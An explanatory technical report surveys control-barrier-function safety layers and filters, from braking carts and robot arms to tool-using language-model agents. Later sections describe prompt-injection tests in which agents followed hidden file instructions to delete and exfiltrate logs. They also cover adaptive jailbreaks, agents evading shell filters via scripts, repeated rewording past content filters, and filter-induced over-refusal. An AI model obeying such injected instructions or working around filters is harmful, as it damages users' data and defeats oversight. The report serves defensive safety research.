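A robot may never reach its target even if the controller has no unwanted stopping points. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) combines barrier functions with modulation, which redirects the robot's velocity along the surface of an obstacle. Around a concave obstacle, such as a U-shaped wall, the robot can keep circling close to the surface without getting far enough away to go around it. The barrier condition holds throughout because it depends only on the current state, not on the route to the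 target.

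## How well do the guarantees hold on physical machines?

On a real machine, a barrier layer's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. In the earlier braking example, a cart that starts 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s is on the edge of the safe set calculated for brakes that deliver 5 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the cart hits the wall at $\sqrt{100-2\cdot4\cdot10}\approx4.5$ m/s, even if it brakes fully from the start.

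Starting farther from the wall softens the impact but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the brakes always deliver four-fifths of the commanded force, and the cart starts 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s with $\alpha=1$. The layer recomputes its limit from the current distance and speed, so it commands harder braking than it would with good brakes. But the cart is still moving at about 3.6 m/s when the margin $h$ reaches zero. From there, even commanding full braking is not enough, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s.

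### Adding a bound on the disturbance

The ordinary barrier condition tolerates some error. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) proved in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that under a small enough disturbance the state stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe set, and that this set grows with the disturbance. But their proof needs the barrier condition to hold just outside the safe set too, and the cart's brakes are too weak to satisfy it there.

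A robust barrier condition makes the allowance explicit. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, add a disturbance $w$ to the dynamics, so that $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a+g_w(s)\,w$, and assume that its size never exceeds a known bound $\bar w$. The action must then satisfy

$$\nabla h^\top f+\nabla h^\top g\,a\;\ge\;-\alpha(h)+\kappa(h)\,\lVert\nabla h^\top g_w\rVert\,\bar w$$

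The last term is the largest reduction in $\dot h$ that the disturbance can cause, multiplied by a factor $\kappa(h)$. This factor equals 1 at the boundary of the safe set and can be smaller inside it because, by Nagumo's theorem, forward invariance depends only on $\dot h$ at the boundary.

For the cart, the missing braking force counts as a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² towards the wall. Adding it to the old condition would require braking at 6 m/s² at the edge, which the controller can't command. The designer therefore has to shrink the safe set too, by using $h=d-v^2/8$, the margin for brakes of 4 m/s². The limit becomes

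$$a\;\le\;-4+\frac{4\alpha h}{v}-\kappa(h)$$

At the edge this requires a command of −5 m/s², and the cart stops in time with either set of brakes.

The robust constraint makes the cart brake earlier. At 15 metres and 10 m/s with $\alpha=1$, the original limit was −2.5 m/s². The robust limit is −4 m/s² if $\kappa$ is always 1, and about −3.2 m/s² with $\kappa(h)=2/(1+e^{h})$, one of the choices that Agrawal and Panagou suggest. The smaller safe set also lowers the highest safe speed at every distance by about 11%, for example from 10 to 8.9 m/s at 10 metres. Assuming brakes at half strength would lower it by 29%. These limits apply on every approach, even if the cart's brakes are perfect, so the designer has a reason to measure the brakes carefully instead of choosing a very cautious bound.

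### When the state is only an estimate

The formulas also assume that the controller has the exact distance and speed. A real controller has only estimates, which a program called an observer computes from sensor readings. Agrawal and Panagou point out that an observer and a controller designed separately may fail to keep a system safe even when nothing disturbs it.

One of two proposed remedies is for observers whose error has a known bound $M(t)$ that doesn't grow over time. If the margin $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of error in the state, the true margin is non-negative whenever the estimated margin is at least $L\,M(t)$. The controller therefore keeps the estimated state in the smaller set where $h \ge L\,M(t)$, which expands as $M(t)$ shrinks.

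The second remedy needs only a region that always contains the true state. The controller chooses an action that satisfies the robust barrier condition for every state in that region. Suppose the cart's estimated distance can be wrong by 0.5 metres and its estimated speed by 0.5 m/s. When the estimates are 15 metres and 10 m/s, the cart might be at 14.5 metres and moving at 10.5 m/s. Ignoring any disturbance, that worst case lowers the acceleration limit from −2.5 to about −3.3 m/s². At an estimated speed of 10 m/s, full braking has to begin at 11.5 metres instead of 10, and the speed error accounts for about two-thirds of the extra distance.

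For a wheel sensor or a radar, the manufacturer's specifications are a starting point for these error bounds. A neural network that estimates distance from a camera image has no such specification. Agrawal and Panagou describe an earlier vision-based method that assumes each measurement yields a ball containing the true state. The designer would have to estimate the ball's radius from test images, which gives a statistical bound for conditions like those in the test. If the network misses an obstacle entirely, no reasonable radius is large enough.

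### Driving from camera images

One experiment separates the effect of the layer from the effect of the state estimate. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts a BarrierNet layer at the end of a network that drives a car from front-camera images. The barrier layer uses the earlier layers' estimates of the car's position in its lane and the position of an obstacle. The researchers trained the network to imitate a conventional controller on about 400,000 images from VISTA, a simulator that builds new camera views from recordings of real drives.

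In simulated tests with an obstacle on the road, they measured how often the car crashed and how close it came to the obstacle:

| Controller | Crash rate | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer, state estimated from images | 28% | 0.55 m |
| Barrier layer, true state | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate, and giving it the true state instead of an estimate cut the remaining crashes by about nine-tenths, so most of those crashes came from wrong estimates. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the last 3% may come from differences between the model and the simulated car, and from motion between samples. Crashes became more frequent as the estimation errors grew. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position did the most harm, because they can put the obstacle on the wrong side of the car. A safety margin can't sensibly cover such errors,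 since the car would have to leave room on both sides of every obstacle.

They also work around BarrierNet's fixed number of constraints. The layer has a fixed set of disks, places one over each obstacle, and moves the spare ones off the road, where they help keep the car in its lane. The experiments involved only one obstacle at a time, so they don't show how well this works in traffic.

There is much less real-world evidence. Xiao and colleagues drove a Lexus on a snowy rural test site. For safety, they mostly inserted virtual obstacles into the camera's view and ran only a minimal test with a real parked car. In one of the two plotted cases, the barrier layer left more room around the obstacle, and in the other it avoided a car that the uncorrected controller would have hit. They report no crash rate. The tyres slipped on the ice, and at one point the car was slow to return to the road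 even with the steering wheel fully turned. Their vehicle model has no term for tyre slip, so this is the same kind of mismatch as the cart's weak brakes.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a barrier function to such a model without retraining it. They call their system, AEGIS, a safety constraint layer, but no gradient passes through it, so in this report's terms it is a safety filter.

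Most of AEGIS consists of working out where the obstacle is:

- A separate vision-language model reads the instruction and the image and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
- An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn its outline into a cloud of points in space.
- The program discards the outlying fifth of the points, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it.
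- A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper, and the distance between the two serves as the barrier function.

The filter then changes the arm's proposed velocity as little as possible, using a quadratic program with one linear constraint. This takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in simulation with 16 household tasks, each with an obstacle either near the target object or directly in the arm's path. With 50 episodes for each of the 32 combinations, this gives 1,600 episodes. They ran the tests once with the arm free to move and turn its gripper, and once with the turning disabled:

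| | Without AEGIS | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision, full movement | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, full movement | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Episodes without a collision, no turning | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Tasks completed, no turning | 50.9% | 68.1% |

Collisions didn't end an episode, so a robot could knock something over and still complete its task. Without the filter and with full movement, robots collided with something and still completed their task in at least 40% of episodes, since far more episodes succeeded than avoided a collision.

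Even with the filter, the robot collided with something in 31% of episodes with full movement, although Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle. The proof applies only if the system identifies the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to cases where these conditions failed because the system picked the wrong object, located it inaccurately, or discarded points that belonged to the obstacle and so underestimated its size. The filter protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

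Avoiding an obstacle sometimes caused a different failure, because the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The model then moved erratically and didn't recover. In the longest tasks with full movement, the success rate fell from 54.3% without the filter to 46.3% with it. Adding a correction after training has this weakness, which also appeared with the simpler robots in earlier sections.

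Two later proposals use the barrier condition differently. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints to a whole sequence of actions while the model generates it, instead of correcting only the next action. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the system records barrier corrections during data collection without applying them, trains the model on these records, and then runs the model without a filter. That may reduce erratic behaviour after a correction, but it turns the hard constraint back into a soft one.

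Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, in two tasks with two levels of difficulty each. The arm hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it. The results are on video, without trial counts, so the collision rate is unknown.

Small sample sizes are a general problem with hardware tests. The drone experiments on training with a filter had five flights per policy, and the humanoid that trained with a barrier and walked without one was shown only in individual runs. Even 15 trials without a collision would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 18%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a collision.

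### Limits on a real robot's joint speeds

A joint speed limit avoids most of these difficulties because the controller sets the joint positions itself and can check the limit without a camera. Pham and colleagues included such limits in OptLayer, which they ran on an industrial arm in 2017. A more recent layer has been tested on a real robot, with trial counts reported.

*DiffOG* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer to policies that learn from human demonstrations and output a short sequence of joint positions at a time. The layer solves a quadratic program that limits the change in each joint position from one step to the next and favours smooth motion. A transformer reads the proposed sequence and computes the matrix $Q$ of the objective, so training can adapt the layer's corrections to the task while the limits stay fixed. The program has a solution whenever each lower limit is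 below its upper limit. When the robot is running, one more constraint connects each new sequence to the last action of the previous one.

They trained the layer to reproduce the demonstrated motions within the limits, and left the policy underneath unchanged. For comparison, they enforced the same limits by clipping each step in turn and by a penalty method that repeatedly reduces violations across the whole sequence. The robot was ALOHA, a platform with two arms, and each method had 15 trials per task:

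| Task | No limits | DiffOG | Clipping | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cups and a bowl | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Move a glass with a spoon balanced on it | 3 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

In the first task, DiffOG imposed the limits without reducing the success rate, while clipping often made the arm miss the bowl. In the second task, jerky motion makes the spoon fall, so the limits and the smoothing helped. With 15 trials, the differences between 9 and 2 successes and between 10 and 3 are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 10 and 7 could easily be.

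The simulated results come from many more runs and are more mixed. In a tool-hanging task, the policy succeeded 83% of the time without limits, 82% with DiffOG and 59% with clipping. In a task where two arms move objects, DiffOG succeeded 89% of the time and a version with a fixed objective instead of a learned one 84%, which suggests that training the layer helped. In several easier tasks, the three ways of enforcing the limits did about equally well. Tightening the limits too far lowered the success rate even with a trained layer.

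The guarantee covers only the joint positions that the layer commands, and the real joints follow these commands only as accurately as their motors allow. It doesn't cover collisions, since an arm can hit a person while moving within its speed limit. Solving for a whole sequence also adds computing time, which on the stacking task was 64 milliseconds on a graphics card, in addition to the policy's 153.

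## Can constraint layers make open-ended AI agents safe?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by issuing tool calls, such as opening a web page, running a shell command or sending an email, and reading the results. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the language model as a feedback controller and the surrounding software as the machine it controls. A designer who gave the agent a layer like the braking cart's would not get the same guarantee, because that guarantee depends on several premises, most of which fail for an agent with a browser and a shell. The earlier proofs barely mention these premises because they are plainly true of a cart.

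### Effects that go around the layer

The cart can change its distance from the wall only by accelerating or braking, so a layer that limits acceleration covers everything the cart can do. A filter on shell commands doesn't have this coverage. If it rejects any command that deletes files in a protected folder, the agent can still write a script that deletes them and run it, and the filter receives only a command that starts a program. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm, because an installation script downloaded from the web can also delete the files.

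*Containment Verification* (2026) offers proofs about an agent's actions that hold whether or not the model is aligned. The proofs require every external effect to pass through one verified boundary with a fixed list of action types. They don't cover direct Python calls, open access to files or the network, or operating system bugs. A sandbox that blocks the other routes can meet this requirement, but it also removes much of what makes a shell useful.

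### Facts that nobody can measure or predict

The cart's layer needs two numbers, which sensors supply. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules. It must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A layer can enforce the last two rules exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and a flag that records whether access has been revoked. The first rule is harder to enforce because something, usually another model, has to judge whether an email contains personal information, and it makes mistakes.

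Ray shows that no filter can do better than the best trade-off between missed violations and false alarms that the judge's information allows. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 emails, of which 20 contain personal information, and the judge misses 5% of violations and blocks 10% of harmless emails. On average, one email containing personal information gets sent and 98 harmless ones are blocked. If the assistant keeps rewording a blocked email, and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of twenty versions gets through is 64%. Ray therefore warns that error rates measured without a filter may not predict what happens once the filter's blocks change the agent's behaviour. A threshold calibrated on ordinary emails can also fail if someone deliberately disguises the content.

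The cart's layer also needs to predict the effect of each action, which takes two equations, but the effect of clicking "Confirm" on a web page depends on code that runs on someone else's server. A model trained on records of past clicks might predict the effects of nearly all clicks correctly but miss the rare one that matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works on models that predict the consequences of actions, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. Errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

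### Harms that are not a set of states

For the cart, harm means $d<0$, which is either true or false at each moment. Ray proves that a filter that must allow or block each irreversible action before it happens can enforce only policies whose violations become definite after finitely many actions. Such a filter can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A missing confirmation might still arrive later, so a violation never becomes definite, and the filter can't undo a payment it has already allowed.

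Other harms depend on what a message means to its reader. *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation from its scope because checking them requires interpreting the model's output, while the boundary checks only an action's type and arguments. For example, an email with an approved recipient, a permitted length and no forbidden words can still mislead an investor.

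### The nearest allowed action can mean something else

When the cart's layer replaces an acceleration of 2 m/s² with −2.5, the cart still does something sensible. But if an assistant has to pay $1,200 in rent and transfers are capped at $1,000, the nearest allowed payment is $1,000, which leaves the tenant in arrears. With text, the nearest allowed action can be worse than no action. If a filter forbids an email address, the allowed address with the fewest changed letters probably belongs to a stranger.

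Filters for agents therefore rarely use projection. They block the action, prompt the model for another, or substitute one chosen in advance. Ray shows that letting a filter substitute actions doesn't enlarge the class of policies it can enforce, though it can make the filter prevent less useful work. Tool calls are also discrete, so the gradient methods of the earlier sections don't carry over directly. Both agent systems described next are filters outside the policy, not differentiable layers.

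### Recovery instead of refusal

As long as the cart stays in its safe set, it can always fall back safely on full braking. A language model's usual fallback is to refuse. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing can itself be dangerous. For example, if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and stops giving commands, the car crashes.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, consists of a monitor and a fallback policy, which they train together. If $\ell(s)$ is the distance from failure in state $s$, the monitor estimates

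$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

which is the closest the system will come to failure if it follows the best possible policy $\pi$ from now on. A negative value means that nothing can prevent the failure any more. In one of their tests, an agent has to keep an online shopping basket under $50 and has time to remove only five items before checkout. A basket worth $90 is still recoverable if its five dearest items cost more than $40 together. That sum plays the same role as the cart's stopping distance.

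They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to estimate this value from text descriptions of the situation. In a simulated driving task, ReGuard's own policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version given the exact state instead of text. A policy trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions did so in 44.4%. ReGuard also protected larger language models it hadn't been trained with. A conventional guardrail that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because its interventions ended the simulation, and it didn't raise the share of runs that reached the goal.

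ReGuard does not guarantee safety, because its trained network only approximates the formula that defines the safe states exactly. Its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy then failed. In the shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight baskets under budget, the same number as GPT-4o without special training. Pandya and colleagues also note that their method needs a simulator that can reliably determine whether an outcome was safe, and for many agent tasks nobody has one.

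### Certificates computed from logs

Baheri and Wei give a proof for a narrower setting. The designer picks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder, whether it has write permission and whether it has the user's confirmation. The answers make up the state. The filter lists the tool calls permitted in each state, always including one that hands control to a human.

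The filter's designer estimates from logs how often each call leads from one state to another, then assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the harmful one never occurred in 4,000 logged uses. With 100 combinations of state and call to cover at 95% confidence, the designer's bound still allows the harmful outcome a probability of about 3.2%. An agent able to repeat the call ten times could then have up to a 28% chance of causing harm.

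The general calculation works backwards from the end of the task:

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal D(s)}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

Here $\mathcal D(s)$ is the set of permitted calls, $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ is the set of probabilities that the data can't rule out, and $\bar V_k(s)$, which equals 1 in harmful states, bounds the chance of harm within $k$ more calls. The algorithm removes calls one at a time until the bound at the starting state is within a chosen budget. The first maximum covers every possible choice of calls, so the result holds for any language model behind the filter, including a later replacement.

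The test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to change protected files, but only after getting confirmation. The logs came from a well-behaved scripted agent and contained no accidents. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities gave accidents zero probability and forbade nothing. With this filter, an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The robust filter forbade about 4% of the combinations of state and call, and the adversary never caused harm.

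They then put language models behind the same filter. In 39 of each model's 150 episodes, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. The table shows three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model:

| Model | Harm, no filter | Harm, filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
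| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The middle model did better with the filter because it tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the filter blocked that call and prompted the model again, the model asked for confirmation. Across all seven controllers, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm.

The proof assumes that, given the current facts on the designer's list and the chosen call, nothing else in the history affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei derive how much a small error in this assumption can raise the bound. If the history can shift half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, the bound can rise by half a point per call. Over ten calls that is five points, which is all of the 5% allowed in the file-system test. Their statistical check can detect a bad list, as it did when they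 deleted the confirmation fact, but it can't show that a list is good.

They also assume that the designer knows every possible outcome of each call and that handing control to a human is always safe. Both assumptions are reasonable for a file system with six kinds of call, but a browser can lead to any page on the web, and stopping partway through a bank transfer or software update may not be safe.

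### An exact layer for text, but only for its form

The closest thing to an exact constraint layer in a language model is grammar-constrained decoding. A language model writes one token, a word or part of one, at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Constrained decoding gives zero probability to the tokens that would break a formal grammar:

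$$p_i=\frac{m_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for the rest. This is a hard constraint in the full sense. The formula is also differentiable in the scores of the allowed tokens, so a developer could train through it as a layer, although it works equally well as an addition to a finished model.

Even here, the decoder has to look ahead. Suppose the output is limited to 100 tokens and every opening bracket must be closed. If $n$ tokens remain and $k$ brackets are open, the margin $h=n-k$ must stay non-negative. At $h=0$ the decoder can only close a bracket, much as the cart at the edge of its safe set can only brake. The decoder can enforce this because the grammar fully defines valid output.

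The grammar restricts the form of an action but not its meaning. It can require a payment request to contain a recipient from a fixed list and an amount below $1,000, but it can't ensure that the recipient is the right one or that the user wanted the payment. It can also block a sensible answer. If a model assigns 90% probability to asking a question and 10% to starting a payment, and the grammar permits only payments, the constrained model starts a payment every time.

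### Barrier functions on hidden states

To constrain meaning, some researchers apply the barrier to a language model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes at each token and that summarizes the text so far. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a small network $b$ to be non-negative on hidden states from harmless responses and negative on those from harmful ones. Their system, BarrierSteer, then uses $b$ as a control barrier function.

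At each token, the hidden state would move from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$. BarrierSteer replaces this step with the nearest step $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b(x_t)^\top u+\alpha\,b(x_t)\ge0$$

A closed-form correction like the safety layer's takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token. BarrierSteer's formula is differentiable, but the method acts only when the trained model is running, so it is a safety filter on the hidden state.

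Tran and colleagues prove that a corrected step satisfies the barrier condition. Their model of the hidden state lets the filter take a step of any size in any direction, so they avoid the feasibility problems of real machines, whose actuators have limits. But the proof covers only the learned score and a one-step approximation of how the hidden state changes. With their usual setting, $\alpha=0.01$, the condition allows a hidden state already on the harmful side to recover by as little as 1% per token, and at that rate halving the violation would take about 69 tokens. They state that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended property and doesn't extend to the text itself.

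The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. The table shows how often attacks got harmful answers out of four models. The standard attacks are an average over nine methods that the researchers also used in training, with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack optimizes its prompts against the defended model, and the barrier's training included no examples of it:

| Model | Standard attacks, before | Standard attacks, after | Adaptive attack, before | Adaptive attack, after |
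|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated known attacks, but attackers who adapted to it still succeeded about half the time on Gemma and 20–25% of the time on two other models. A hard constraint on harmful text would block these adapted attacks too.

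Tran and colleagues report that the models stayed useful, which is true for most of their tests, but Qwen2's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on that model to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution, compared with 29% at the usual setting. Choosing $\alpha$ involves the same trade-off between safety and task performance as tuning a penalty weight, except that the designer can adjust $\alpha$ after training.

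### A safety margin for an idealized transformer

An ordinary barrier function lets a system come arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe set. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) require a minimum distance from that edge. They treat the layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, as continuous time, so that each token's representation moves like a physical object. The filter pushes on the first token, and a toxicity score depends on the last. The push affects the score only through the score's second derivative, just as the cart's acceleration affects its distance.

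If $h$ is the distance of the score from its toxicity threshold and $\varepsilon$ is the required margin, they use the barrier Lyapunov function

$$V(h)=\log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}$$

which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is 0.69 at $h=0.2$ and 2.4 at $h=0.11$. By keeping $V$ bounded, the filter keeps $h$ above the margin. The theorem requires a smooth toxicity score, a push of unlimited strength that the filter updates continuously, and a state that stays in a region where the push has an effect. Singh and colleagues say explicitly that it applies to the idealized model and not to deployed language models, which have separate layers and choose words at random.

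Singh and colleagues tested the filter, which again involves no training, on a simulated transformer with two tokens. Over 150 runs, neither the new filter nor an ordinary barrier filter crossed the toxicity threshold, and the median closest approach was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one. In two runs (1.3%), $h$ still fell below the margin. They suspect the gap between samples, which also affects the cart, but haven't confirmed this.

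### A wet cup over a laptop

Household robots have a known action space and measurable positions, so they meet more of the premises than software agents do. A barrier layer can keep a robot arm from hitting a laptop. But the layer permits the arm to hold a full cup of water ten centimetres above the keyboard, because that isn't a collision. If the robot is to put the cup down on the laptop, a designer may even have to exempt the laptop from the collision constraint. Whether these actions are dangerous depends on what the cup contains and what a laptop is, and a constraint on distance includes neither.

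Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, get this missing knowledge from a large language model. For each object in the scene, their program prompts the model for positions, movements and tilts that would be unsafe given what the robot is holding. If the robot is holding a cup of water near a laptop, the model's output rules out moving above the laptop or rotating the cup, and calls for caution near the laptop. The program extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the robot's reach, fits a smooth shape around this column, and uses the shape as a barrier function. If the robot is holding a dry sponge, the program creates no such column. A quadratic program, acting as a filter outside the policy, then corrects the arm's joint speeds. Brunke and colleagues ran the system on a real arm under human remote control and with learned policies in a kitchen.

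The barrier condition guarantees that the arm stays out of the column, but whether the column covers the danger depends on the language model's answer. If the model misses a hearing aid lying on the table, the quadratic program has no constraint for it. The method is also limited to twelve spatial relations, such as above, under and around, which can't express a rule like "don't give the hot cup to the toddler".

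Another option is to learn the hazard from examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains a barrier on camera images to stop a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents. An earlier kind of learned filter, which intervened only at the last moment, prevented the spill but also kept the robot from lifting the bag. The new filter learns a smoother measure of how close the robot is to spilling, so it can correct the motion earlier and more gently. On a real arm, it raised the share of attempts that completed the task safely from 38% to 80%, though one in five still failed.

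Many systems put a slow language model above a fast, verified controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of such systems, recommends that the language model set goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes while the controller keeps the machine stable. It models the language model's mistakes as a disturbance that is probably small, which suits an error such as a slightly wrong target speed but not overlooking the laptop altogether. The survey also finds that most of these systems lack formal stability proofs.

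### Formal models of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build the missing premises. Their approach combines a world model that describes how the system's actions change its surroundings, a safety specification that states the required property, and a verifier that shows, with a proof or a comparable quantitative assurance, that the system satisfies the specification according to the model. For the braking cart, the equations of motion are the world model, $d\ge0$ is the specification and the barrier argument is the proof.

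The world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's environment require, and where the designer is unsure, it can assume the worst. The filter of Baheri and Wei shows that this can work for a software agent. Their model ignores file contents and tracks a handful of facts, and it treats any call for which it has too little data as if the worst outcome were certain. A company that gives an agent a few well-defined tools could do something similar.

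Making an agent safe with a constraint layer gets harder as the agent's range grows. Under a cautious model of the open web, almost any click would count as potentially harmful, so the only filter that meets the safety requirement is one that always stops the agent. Baheri and Wei point out that such a filter always qualifies but is useless.

A correct proof can also fail to show that an agent is safe. *Containment Verification* notes that its theorem covers an abstract model of the program, not the running Python code. It also describes a case where the proof passes every check although nothing monitors the agent, because part of the safety condition is empty. For example, a rule that protects every file on a list is trivially true if the list is empty.

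*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes the more theoretical objection that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can recognize every policy-compliant behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. This limits what a verified agent can do more than it limits safety, because a verifier can reject whatever it can't prove safe. A barrier condition with a small $\alpha$ already rejects many of the cart's safe actions.

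Specifying the constraint seems to be the most serious difficulty. More data can improve a world model, and a sandbox can close off unwanted routes, but neither helps define what it means for an assistant to mislead someone. For the cart, $d\ge0$ is clearly the right condition, but for an agent that writes emails on someone's behalf, people would first have to agree on the condition and then find a way to check it without relying on another fallible model.
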